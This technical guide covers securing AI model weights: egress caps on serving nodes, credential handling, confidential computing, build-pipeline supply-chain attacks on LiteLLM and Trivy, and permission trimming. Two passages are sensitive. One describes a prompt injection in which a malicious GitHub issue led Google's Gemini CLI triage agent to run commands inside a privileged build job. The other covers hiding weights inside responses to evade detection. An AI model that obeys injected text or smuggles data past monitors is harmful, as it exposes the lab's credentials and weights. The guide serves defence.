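A distributor that can send 10 GB per second takes nearly three hours to send 350 GB to each of 300 nodes, or 105 TB in total. If nodes passed the files to each other instead, the number of nodes with a copy could double every six minutes, and all 300 would have one in under an hour. But serving nodes would then have to accept connections from one another, which gives an attacker more ways to move between them, so running a few distributors is safer.

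### Limiting what a node can send

A serving node should accept requests only from the lab's gateway, and it has little reason to open connections of its own. Sysdig advises letting such nodes reach only model storage and logging services. Nodes that get their weights from a distributor don't need access to storage either. Google Cloud recommends blocking traffic between pods, and from pods to the internet, unless an application needs it. If users can send image URLs, a separate machine with no weights or credentials should fetch the images.

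Inference servers still have to send out their answers, so the lab should limit the volume of that traffic. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on the traffic leaving environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, it expects such limits eventually to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker deep inside its systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, goes further and puts every system that needs direct access to weights, including inference, in isolated enclaves with limited outgoing bandwidth.

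In the example lab, a node that writes 2,500 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 10 KB of text per second. A cap of 100 KB per second would leave room for formatting and busy periods. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the weights at that rate:

| What the attacker controls | Full weights (350 GB) | Compressed weights (88 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 41 days | 10 days |
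| All 300 nodes | 3.2 hours | 49 minutes |

The cap is therefore a good defense against someone who breaks into one node, as long as the gateway enforces it, because an attacker who controls the node could turn off a limit set there. It does much less against someone who controls the whole fleet by tampering with the server software.

A thief could also hide weights inside ordinary-looking responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate verification server that checks responses for hidden messages. According to the paper, this detects theft but doesn't prevent it, and it can't be a lab's only defense.

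### Autoscaling and failover

An autoscaler adds nodes when demand rises, and each new node has to fetch and decrypt the model right away, so keeping the key offline between uses isn't practical. If any permission is missing, users see slow answers or errors. Teams therefore tend to give the whole fleet permanent read access, leave decrypted copies on disks, and let every region read every other region's bucket.

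The lab can instead give each node the loader's rights for the first 15 minutes after launch. If every node restarts once a day, about three of the 300 hold those rights at any moment, except during a rollout. A broker could enforce this by issuing credentials only to nodes that the autoscaler has just started. With that check, an attacker who takes over a node that has been serving for days can't get a new credential for the weights.

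This makes the autoscaler more powerful, because anyone who controls it can launch a node that receives the weights. The lab should restrict it to approved images and a maximum number of nodes, and include the autoscaler when it searches for paths to the release copy.

Serving fleets don't need access to other regions for failover if the release pipeline copies the encrypted files to each region in advance and each region has its own key. At the assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing an extra copy costs $7 a month.

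New nodes can't load the model during a KMS outage, so the lab could keep 15 spare nodes loaded and idle. With eight chips per node, they would cost $240 an hour. That is expensive, but the spares also absorb sudden demand while other nodes load. A smaller lab might prefer an emergency role with wider access that stays disabled until two people approve its use.

### What confidential computing costs

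Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so whoever operates the machine can't read it. For inference, the protection has to cover both the processor and the accelerators. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the whole inference server runs inside a protected virtual machine.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput penalties of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, shrinking as batches and inputs grew.
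- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger ones on a single H100. Matching the unprotected throughput would take 17.7% more machines for a small model and 21.1% more for a larger one. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first token.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 3% for a large model on eight newer B200 chips, and under 1% on a single chip with patched software. The penalty on the eight chips rose to 14% when answers were short. The authors work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures.

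Software settings account for much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid found that the accelerator computes at nearly full speed, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one vLLM test, each step of generating an answer needed about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the usual 4.5. Bundling commands removes most of this delay. An unpatched version of SGLang lost 34–39% of its throughput because the accelerator sat idle while each new token was copied back to the processor.

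With a 3% penalty, the example lab would need about nine extra serving nodes, costing roughly $150 an hour. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, it would need 53 to 63 extra nodes, costing $850 to $1,000 an hour. They also found that the larger model hit its throughput limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and 40 without, so a lab that tests only under light load may buy too few machines.

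Loading slows down much more than serving. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, data moved from the processor to an accelerator at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. Over a single link, the lab's 350 GB would take 100 seconds to load instead of seven. That adds little to a six-minute download. However, they didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, so the full effect on autoscaling is unclear.

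### What confidential computing doesn't protect

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the technology protects against a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from disk. The threats it lists as not covered include vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the key-release service, side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use) and physical attacks.

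The first of those exclusions matters most for a public service, because an attacker who runs code in the inference server is already inside the protected machine, where the weights are readable. Google Cloud gives the same warning about its protected nodes. Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a lab that rents machines from a company it doesn't fully trust, and it doesn't replace the loader split or the traffic limits.

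Configuration mistakes can also undo the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a protected environment can decrypt weights while in debug mode, an attacker can probably extract the weights. They also warn that the list of services the environment may contact can become too broad as its software changes, so the lab should review that list with each new image.

Better hardware might eventually protect the weights even from a compromised server. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for an accelerator that can only run inference, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, with an interface that limits how fast information about the weights can leak. It says that the secure devices that hold encryption keys rest on decades of cryptographic research, and that no equivalent research exists for AI inference.

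## Securing build and release systems that act with broad rights

The loader on a serving node accepts a release copy if the files match a signed list of hashes. If the build system both converts the weights and signs that list, an attacker who controls the build system can sign a tampered model, and all 300 of the example lab's serving nodes will load it. The attacker can also copy the finished weights during conversion.

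Build systems run their work as jobs. When an engineer proposes a change, a job downloads the code and its libraries and runs the tests. Later jobs package the code and deploy it. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects and many companies' code, a file called a workflow lists the steps of each job. The workflow sits in the same repository (a project's code and its history) as the code, so people who can change the code can often change the workflow too.

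A build system often holds passwords for both test and production systems and can change what every user receives. A company would carefully vet an employee with these rights, but the build system runs code from people nobody has vetted for that access, including the lab's engineers, the developers of every imported library and, on a public project, strangers who propose changes. Tests usually run before anyone has reviewed the change, because reviewers want to see the results first. Many build systems also pass secrets to a job as environment variables, which every program in the job can read, so a spelling checker may have access to the password for publishing releases.

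The example lab's researchers make 200 script changes a day. Suppose each change starts five test jobs, and the lab also runs ten builds a day and one weight conversion a week. That comes to about 30,300 jobs in 30 days. If they all share one identity, any of them could read the finished model, though only the four conversions need to.

### How attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call many companies' AI models through one interface. In October 2026 its own release system published a version that stole credentials. Jensen and Wang (2026) gave the company's account two days later in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

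On May 27, someone at LiteLLM saved a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's agent platform, an experimental tool that ran AI coding agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked on October 10, when an attacker used it to get into the platform.

The agents proposed code changes on GitHub, so the platform held a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had no limit on what it could do. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but this kind of token skips that check. The token gave the attacker control of every repository the company had.

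The attacker used the build system to get more credentials. On the evening of October 10, they added workflows to throwaway branches (side copies of the code), and the workflows sent the build system's secrets to an outside address. The secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. According to a timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this took about a minute, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. This happened 11 days before the malicious release (Zanki, 2026, *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*), but nobody seems to have noticed in time.

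On October 21 the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection and pushed the change anyway.

Publishing a release normally required one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish so it could ship fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

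The compromised version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, reached PyPI, the public library of Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC, and container images followed six minutes later. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, build secrets, login keys for other machines and keys for AI services, and every hour it fetched and ran new code from the attacker. If a lab had put this version in a shared container image, the stealer would have run alongside its trainers and evaluators, nearly all of which are Python programs.

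PyPI blocked the package after an hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use.

The images stayed up almost an hour longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the few people with access to its Docker registry. Narrow access can cause such delays, but a lab can avoid them by letting everyone on call use a separate identity that can only withdraw releases.

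### The narrower right that would have stopped it

The platform's agents needed only to propose changes to a few repositories. LiteLLM could have given them their own GitHub identity, with permission only to push code to forks of those repositories and open pull requests from there. An attacker who stole that identity's token could have proposed a malicious change, but a person would have had to accept it. The attacker couldn't have used the token to change the release repository or run workflows that receive secrets.

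Even without owner rights, permission to write to any branch of the main repositories would have been too broad, because the attacker got the two engineers' tokens by adding a branch.

Jensen and Wang stress the failure to replace an exposed key, but the owner's token was probably the worse mistake. Although revoking the key in May would have stopped this attack, keys leak regularly, and any other way into an experimental tool would have led to the same token.

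### Compromises that took other routes

The October attack was LiteLLM's second of the year. The first began with a service account at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws. Trend Micro reports that in late February an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build system and stole the token of the account, aqua-bot. Aqua began replacing its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and it later said the attackers may have seen the new ones.

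On March 19 a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to move 76 of the 77 release tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, an add-on that other projects run in their workflows. A tag is a name, such as "v1.2", that points to one saved version of the code. Builds that requested an old, trusted version by its tag got a credential stealer. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

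LiteLLM's build system installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner without checking its contents, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the passwords for publishing releases (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). Dholakia and Jaff believe the poisoned scanner read those passwords. On March 24 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed up for about 40 minutes. PyPI (2026) also traced the releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

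Attackers had already used this method in March 2025, when they moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 repositories used. The malicious code printed each build's secrets into its log, which anyone could read on public projects.

Google used its coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people filed on the agent's own GitHub repository. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) showed that the text of a malicious public issue could lead to commands running inside the build job. The job kept a cloud credential in a plain file, and the credential's service account could impersonate others, up to one with Editor rights on the project.

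Google said the project was a sandbox for this one task. However, the excess permission came from the recommended setup for Google's official GitHub Action, so companies that followed it may have had the same vulnerability.

### What each control would have done

The table shows whether each of six controls would have protected the project itself from these attacks. Some answers are guesses because the victims haven't published every detail.

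| Control | Trivy | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Google's Gemini job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for testing, building and deploying | Probably | Yes | No | Limits the damage |
| No secrets for untrusted contributions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Federated tokens with tight conditions | Partly | Only with separate jobs | No | No |
| Pinned dependencies | No | Yes | No | No |
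| Provenance checked before deployment | Unclear | Yes, for users who check | Only if the check covers the source | No |
| Human approval | No | No | Only if the owner can't waive it | No |

The October attack on LiteLLM is the hardest to stop because the attacker held an owner's rights, and most of these controls are settings an owner can change.

### Separate identities for testing, building and deploying

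The example lab could divide its build system like this:

| Identity | Code it runs | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Any proposed change | Read the source code |
| Builder | Approved code from the main branch | Save new container images |
| Exporter | The reviewed conversion program | Read the chosen checkpoint, create files in lab-release/ |
| Signer | One small reviewed program | Sign a list of hashes |
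| Deployer | The approved deployment script | Choose which signed version the fleet runs |

Each job should start on a fresh machine. Otherwise a test could leave a tampered file for the next build to pick up, and the separate identities wouldn't help. Shared caches of downloaded libraries create the same problem.

Like the autoscaler, the deployer can launch programs that receive the weights, so the lab should let it launch only reviewed images.

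This separation would have kept the scanner away from LiteLLM's publishing passwords in March. The company adopted it after that attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for tests and scans, and a separate repository for releases. In October the separation worked for a while because the attacker couldn't get a change to the release repository approved. It failed only because one account owned both sides. The lab should therefore keep its release repository in a different GitHub organization with different owners.

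### No secrets for untrusted contributions

GitHub withholds secrets from most jobs started by an outsider's pull request. The `pull_request_target` trigger is an exception. It is meant for workflows that label or comment on pull requests, and it is safe only if the job never runs the proposed code. Trivy's misconfigured workflow used this trigger.

GitHub treats a branch inside the repository as trusted even if nobody has reviewed it. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff removed about 6,000 open branches, leaving attackers fewer to abuse, but the October attacker created new ones. The lab should give secrets only to jobs that run approved code, whoever wrote it.

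The Gemini case shows that text can be untrusted input too. An AI agent that reads public issues should run in a job whose only cloud credential, if it needs one, lets it call its model. The agent can pass its suggested label to a second job, which applies the label only if it is on a fixed list.

None of this would have stopped LiteLLM's March attack, because the scanner was a tool that the company had chosen to trust.

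### Trust conditions for pipeline tokens

GitHub jobs can get cloud roles through workload identity too. A loose trust policy for the example lab's exporter role on AWS might check that the token's audience is AWS's token service, and accept any subject that fits this pattern, in which the asterisk stands for any text:

```
repo:example-lab/*
```

It admits any job in any of the lab's repositories, on any branch. An attacker with one researcher's GitHub account could add a workflow to a throwaway branch and read the final checkpoint. The AWS rule that rejects trust policies without a subject check wouldn't catch it, because the policy does check the subject. A tight version keeps the audience check and accepts only this exact subject:

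```
repo:example-lab/release:environment:production
```

Only jobs in the repository called "release" that use the environment called "production" now qualify. A GitHub environment is a named set of deployment rules. When a job uses one, the token's subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch, so the lab has to restrict the branch in the environment's own settings, by allowing only "main" to deploy there. On Google Cloud, a single condition can test all three:

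```
assertion.repository == "example-lab/release" &&
assertion.ref == "refs/heads/main" &&
assertion.environment == "production"
```

Two conditions on a token's subject admit more than they appear to. "repo:example-lab/release:*" is limited to one repository but admits all its branches and proposed changes. "repo:example-lab*", without the slash, also admits a stranger's organization called "example-lab-tools". Organizations can change the format of the subject, so an engineer should copy it from a real token.

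Federated tokens would have left the March attackers no stored publishing password to steal, provided the scanner ran in a separate job that couldn't request a token. LiteLLM then adopted PyPI's version, Trusted Publishing, which accepts releases only from a named workflow. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, argues that a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package with this setup. The October attack contradicts that, because the attacker used engineers' accounts to run the permitted workflow. Google's Gemini job also used federation, but it didn't help because the malicious commands ran inside a job that the cloud correctly recognized.

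If Trivy had used short-lived tokens, a token stolen in February would have expired long before March 19, but the attacker could still have used it on the day of the theft.

### Pinned dependencies

A build should pin each outside add-on to the full hash of its code, since a hash, unlike a tag, can't be moved to different code. This would have protected the projects that used Trivy's add-on or tj-actions, unless they updated during the attack. For ordinary packages, the lab can record the exact version and a hash of the file. If LiteLLM's build had done this, it would have rejected the compromised copy of Trivy in March. Pinning covers only what the build file names, so a pinned add-on that downloads the newest version of another tool is still a risk.

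Pinned versions also have to change eventually, and an update made while a malicious release is available installs the malware. Dholakia and Jaff planned a cooldown period before adopting new versions. PyPI blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases after about 40 minutes in March and 103 minutes in October, so a lab that waited one day before installing anything new would have avoided both.

A one-day delay also holds back security fixes, and attackers tried the LMDeploy flaw on a decoy server within 13 hours. The lab can let an urgent fix skip the delay if a second person approves it.

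### Signatures and provenance

A signature doesn't prove that software is safe. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the October release, so anyone who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

In November the company replaced its stored signing key with signatures tied to the workflow's identity. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) gives users a command that checks whether an image came from the release workflow on the main branch. The check would catch an image published with a stolen registry password. But it would probably have passed the October images, because the attacker ran the real release workflow after changing where it got its code.

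Catching that attack required comparing the package with the real source. Singh found that the published source package matched a commit on LiteLLM's main branch except for five edited files. In one of them, the attacker had added a line that made the build include a folder of malware. No public commit contained the line or the folder.

But legitimate releases also contained the other four edits, and the release's tag pointed to an earlier commit that gave the version number as 1.108.0. A user who rejected every mismatch would also have rejected good releases, and would probably soon have turned the check off.

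The example lab can be stricter with its own models, because it controls both ends. The signer could produce a provenance record for each release copy, containing:

- the version and hash of the checkpoint, as the checkpoint writer recorded them
- the hash of the conversion program's image, and its settings
- the names of the people who approved the release

The loader would then reject any release copy that has no valid record or whose record names an unapproved conversion program. To detect tampering during the conversion itself, a second machine under a different identity can repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. Reading the 2 TB checkpoint again takes about 33 minutes. The lab should test beforehand that two untampered conversions produce identical files, since small software differences can change the output.

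### Human approval before a pipeline touches weights

LiteLLM had a good approval rule until the company relaxed it, but Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. An approval step on GitHub only protects against people without GitHub admin rights, so approval for weights has to happen in a system where a GitHub owner has no rights.

The example lab already keeps its encryption keys in a separate AWS account. It can remove the exporter from the key policy's list of readers and require two people to sign in to that account with hardware security keys and create a grant for one checkpoint. They delete the grant when the conversion ends. Someone with a GitHub owner's stolen token could still start conversion jobs, but none could decrypt the checkpoint. With four releases a month and 15 minutes for each approver, this takes two hours of staff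 time a month.

The approvers should see the checkpoint's number, the hash of the conversion program and any changes to the program since the last release. Otherwise they will approve whatever they are sent. An attacker who tampers with the program before the approvers see it can still get the weights, so approval doesn't replace code review.

Human approval would not have protected Trivy, whose attackers moved tags directly, or LiteLLM in March, when the attackers had the publishing passwords. A person also could not reasonably approve every run of a job that sorts public issues.

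Engineers will be under pressure to bypass the rule when a release goes badly and users are complaining, much as happened at LiteLLM. The lab can relieve most of that pressure by letting the deployer return the fleet to the previous signed version without new approval. A rollback needs no conversion and no access to the checkpoints, and it gives the engineers time to do the next release properly.

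## Cutting permissions down to what is used

A new identity such as the signer can start with only the rights it needs. Older accounts are harder, because somebody has to work out which of their accumulated rights a program still uses. The usual approach is to look at what an account has done and remove the rights it hasn't used. This can leave rights that no program needs. It can also remove a right that a program does need, and the mistake may stay hidden for months until the program next tries to use that right.

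### The trimming loop

1. Log everything the account does, including reads and writes of stored files, for at least one full training run.
2. Derive a smaller policy from the logs, the program's code or both.
3. Test it. Give the smaller policy to a copy of the role, run the program's usual tasks and its recovery steps, and try several actions that should now fail.
4. Enforce it, and keep the old policy ready so that the engineer on call can put it back within minutes.
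5. Watch for refused requests and find the cause of each one.
6. Repeat after every run and whenever the program changes.

Cloud providers often leave logging of file reads and writes off because it costs extra. For checkpoints, the cost is trivial. At an assumed ten cents per 100,000 entries, logging the example lab's 184,320 saves in a 30-day run would cost about 18 cents.

Step 5 needs an alert on refused requests, because a program may ignore a refusal and carry on without its backup copy, for example. Refusals should be rare after trimming, so any that remain are also a good sign of an intruder. If an evaluator tries to open the release bucket, for instance, the alert should lead to a phone call.

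Permissions can also grow without anyone at the lab changing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta mention that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added permission to read S3 files to a ready-made policy that its support service uses.

### What AWS and Google derive from logs

AWS and Google Cloud both offer tools for step 2. AWS's tool reads a role's history in CloudTrail and drafts a policy from it (*IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*). Google Cloud's compares the permissions an account holds with those it has used (*Overview of role recommendations*).

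| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 90 days, which the administrator chooses | Up to 90 days. It waits for 90 days of data by default, or 30 or 60 for roles on a project |
| Result | A draft policy with blanks for the resources | Advice to revoke a role or replace it with a smaller one |
| Reads of stored files | Shows that the role used S3, but not which actions it took on files | Covers roles on whole buckets, but not roles with conditions |
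| Role passing | Never included | Flags service accounts that can act as accounts in another project |

The AWS tool doesn't show whether the evaluator read, saved or deleted checkpoints, which is what a lab most needs to know. The administrator has to add the file actions by hand and may add them all if hurried. The lab can find the actions the evaluator used in its own storage log. The tool also drafts a policy only for the role, so the lab still has to trim bucket and key policies separately.

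The draft policy leaves out the right to pass roles, so if the lab replaced its scheduler's policy with the draft, the scheduler couldn't launch the next job. The lab has to add the right back by hand, naming only the roles that past jobs received.

The analysis of a busy role may also cover less than 90 days, because IAM Access Analyzer processes at most 25 GB of logs and 100,000 log files per policy, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*.

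Google's tool uses machine learning to recommend keeping some permissions that an account hasn't used but probably will, based on which permissions Google's customers tend to use together. This should make the lab less likely to remove permissions the account needs, but the lab has to check that the tool hasn't recommended keeping a right to read weights. Google Cloud never applies the recommendations automatically.

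Google's tool makes no recommendations for grants that have conditions. If the lab has used a condition to limit the evaluator to one run's folder, and the evaluator stopped using that folder months ago, the tool won't flag the grant. It also doesn't cover Kubernetes permissions, so it would miss the notebook account's right to create pods.

### Reading permissions from code

Logs exist only after a program has run, usually with overly broad permissions. A tool that reads the program's code can produce a policy before the first run, and it can find rare branches, such as recovery, that haven't run yet.

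*IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy et al., 2026) describes such a tool from AWS. It finds each AWS call in the code, looks up the permission the call needs, and adds permissions for any further calls that one AWS service makes to another on the program's behalf.

The last step matters for a checkpoint writer, whose code may never mention KMS even though its saves need permission to generate a data key. In one benchmark that required this permission, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, included it in one of 120 attempts to write the policy.

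Looking up the right permission is difficult. AWS has more than 20,000 separate actions, and *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* found AWS's documentation inadequate for working out which permissions a given call needs. The researchers had to work out the permissions themselves for 707 methods in one of AWS's programming libraries.

Filieri and colleagues tested their tool's policies for both missing and excess permissions. They first found the smallest working policy for each of ten small applications by removing actions until the application broke. The tool's policies were enough to run nine of the ten. Depending on the programming language, the policies allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the smallest policy, while the best combination of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many.

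They then swapped the policies into a working chatbot application, one program at a time, and looked for refused requests. Eleven of the twelve programs ran without trouble. The twelfth failed 12 of its 16 tests because it read its settings through a helper library, and the tool recognizes only direct calls to AWS.

This blind spot is probably worse for AI labs, since training code often saves checkpoints through a library. The tool also can't determine bucket names, so it uses wildcards. An evaluator with an unedited policy could then read every bucket in the account. The lab can take the list of actions from the tool but has to add the folders itself.

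### What PrivLess found in 789 applications

PrivLess, the tool that Yeboah-Duako and Datta built, also reads code, but uses it to measure how much access developers had granted beyond what their programs needed. It works as follows:

1. It builds a table that matches each AWS call to the permission it needs, using six methods that draw on AWS's documentation, software libraries and ready-made policies. A weighted vote settles disagreements.
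2. It traces the code of each function (here, a small program that AWS runs on demand), including any other code it calls, and collects the AWS calls.
3. It looks up the permissions and drops any that the developer hadn't granted. It then adds back some of the developer's other grants that the code may need indirectly, such as the right to write logs.
4. It counts everything left over in the developer's policy as excess.

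The researchers ran it on 789 open-source applications and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. The paper's introduction reports an average of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 needed per application, while its results section reports 683.37 and 2.40. But a typical application had nine permissions and needed one. The 184 applications that used wildcards in their lists of actions held about 98% of the permissions in the study.

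The other headline numbers also need care. The introduction reports a 3.60-fold excess of permissions where each function had its own policy, and a 95.94-fold excess where all functions shared one. The results show a smaller gap between the two groups, with 41% of permissions removable in the first and 74% in the second. The first group also had only 52 applications. The claim that 18.8% of applications had needless escalation rights is doubtful too. The paper equates that share with 93 applications, which is only 11.8% of 789, and 19 applications did need such rights.

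The researchers tested the smaller policies on 31 functions from five applications. On a local imitation of AWS, 29 behaved as before. Only 21 did on AWS itself, mostly because one application wouldn't deploy there. The researchers traced only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed, and it came from another call through an outside library. However, they counted a function as unchanged if it failed under both the original and the smaller policy, which made the test easier to pass.

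The study has limited relevance to AI labs. It covered small programs on AWS Lambda, which are very different from a month-long training job, and it excluded insiders and access granted by a bucket's own policy. More importantly, the number of permissions an account has is a poor measure of how well weights are protected. An account whose only permission is to read every file in the checkpoint bucket would look almost perfect by this measure.

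Two of the findings probably do carry over. Of the 789 applications, 630 used wildcards in the resources they named, and 354 of those had a wildcard covering every resource. Rights for deploying software also tend to end up in the accounts that run it. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of 570 granted permissions were for a deployment service that none of its functions ever called. A lab may well find similar leftover deployment permissions in its serving role.

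### Comparing the two lists

Filieri and colleagues suggest writing the first policy from code and trimming it later from logs. It is also worth comparing the two lists directly, because the differences point to mistakes in each:

| Does the code need it? | Do the logs show it? | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary work | Keep it |
| Yes | No | A rare task such as recovery | Run the task, then decide |
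| No | Yes | A library or another service made the call, or a person or an intruder used the account | Find out which |
| No | No | A leftover | Remove it |

PrivLess took about three minutes per application on average. At that speed, one machine would need about 11 hours to check the 200 scripts that the example lab's researchers change in a day. That is feasible overnight, but the lab should start with the exporter, the writer and the restorer, because they rarely change and matter much more.

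### Measuring what trimming gets wrong

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a prediction. They derive it from one period of logs and score it on the next, with two measures:

needs met = requests made and allowed ÷ all requests made

excess = possible requests allowed but never made ÷ all possible requests never made

Suppose the example lab's evaluator can read 360 of 3,600 checkpoints, and in the next month it reads 30 of them and requests no others. Its permissions cover everything it needed, but they also cover 330 of the 3,570 checkpoints it didn't need, an excess of 9.2%. A policy that listed only the checkpoints the evaluator read last month would have less excess but would block access to every new checkpoint.

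Sanders and Yue tested policies derived from 7 to 60 days of logs, using 4.7 million entries from 38 people at a software company. Policies based on longer periods generally covered more of the permissions people needed but also granted more that they didn't need. The test excluded machine accounts because they behaved so consistently that it was easy to derive a tight policy for them. This is encouraging for a lab, where most accounts belong to machines.

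Their first measure counts every request equally, though, so it hides the failures a lab should fear most. Suppose a role saves a training run's 184,320 checkpoint files, and AWS then refuses all 512 reads when the job restarts after a crash. The policy allowed 99.7% of the requests the role needed, but the run cannot continue.

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, tested a log-based tool on three months of logs from 11 roles in real AWS accounts. The tool keeps the structure of the existing policy and narrows each part of it, including folder names and network addresses, so the result is easy to compare with the original. It removed 76% of the allowed actions on average. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with Restricter, a tool that uses an access log to tighten each rule of a policy.

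D'Antoni and colleagues then gave their tool only the first part of each log and checked the new policy against the whole log. With the first 10%, about nine days, the policy for one role allowed only 62% of the requests. With the first half, every policy allowed every request. The roles that needed more of the log had created files and other resources early on, and deleted or moved them later.

A training run follows much the same pattern. It saves checkpoints for weeks, and somebody exports the model and cleans up only at the end. A policy based on the first week of the example lab's run would leave out the permissions needed for export and cleanup.

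The same researchers also tried to turn lists of unused actions into rules that deny them. For all six roles they tested, the first version produced a rule that denied every action on every resource. Listing the denied actions separately fixed the problem, but the failure is a good reason not to let a tool apply its own results.

Narrowing permissions by folder name can also leave too much access. If an evaluator has read from run-041 and run-042, a tool that keeps only the shared beginning of the names will allow any folder starting with "run-04", including run-043 to run-049. The lab should list the runs one by one and end each folder name with a slash.

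### A recovery right that looks unused

The example lab's restorer runs about ten times a month, so any reasonable log will include it. Suppose the lab also has a backup restorer, which reads a second copy of the checkpoints when the main copies are damaged. The lab needs it about once every 120 days.

The backup restorer runs on day 1. On day 100 an administrator checks the previous 90 days, sees no activity, and removes its permission to read the backups. On day 121 a crash damages the latest checkpoints, the scheduler starts the backup restorer, and AWS denies its requests. The 512 training nodes, which together cost $8,192 an hour, sit idle. If it takes three hours to find the cause and wake someone who can restore the permission, the lab loses about $25,000.

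This isn't especially bad luck. If an account's uses come at random, on average T days apart, the chance that a period of w days contains none of them is e^(−w/T), which the table gives for several periods. The AWS Security Blog uses 15 days in its walk-through of policy generation, and D’Antoni and colleagues used 180 days of findings from AWS's separate search for unused access.

| Average time between uses | 15 days of logs | 90 days of logs | 180 days of logs |
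|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30 days | 61% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 120 days | 88% | 47% | 22% |
| 365 days | 96% | 78% | 61% |

With 90 days of logs, the backup restorer has almost an even chance of looking unused. The lab would need about 360 days of logs to bring that chance below 5%. Keeping logs that long is sensible, but basing permissions on a longer period also preserves rights that programs stopped needing months ago. Sanders and Yue measured this trade-off.

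### Keeping the rare rights

If the backup restorer reads a real checkpoint in a recovery drill every 60 days, every 90-day log will contain at least one use. At one gigabyte per second, copying a 2 TB checkpoint to the four evaluation nodes takes 33 minutes and uses about $35 of computing, at $2 per chip-hour. The drill also shows whether the backup can be loaded. It has to run under the backup restorer's own role, because a drill under an administrator's account would succeed even if the restorer had lost its rights. The copy should be deleted from the nodes right after the drill.

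Some tasks are too disruptive to rehearse often, such as moving the whole serving fleet to another region. The lab can keep a list of permissions for these tasks that are exempt from trimming, each with an owner, a reason and an expiry date, perhaps 180 days ahead. When the date arrives, the owner either runs the task or loses the permission, which keeps the exemption from becoming standing access. The owner should get a reminder several weeks before the date, because losing a permission during an outage does the same damage whether it expired or a tool removed it.

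The lab can also run trial denials. Each night, a script replays the day's logged requests against a smaller draft policy and lists the ones it would have blocked, while the old policy stays in force. This catches mistakes like the missing right to generate data keys before they stop a run. The trial should last for a whole training run, including the release at the end, and include a drill, because a replay can't test a request that nobody made. It also can't show what a program would have done after a refusal.

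The last check before enforcement is that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. D'Antoni and colleagues did this with a policy checker in AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which is much more reliable than reading the two policies side by side.

### When the log contains the wrong actions

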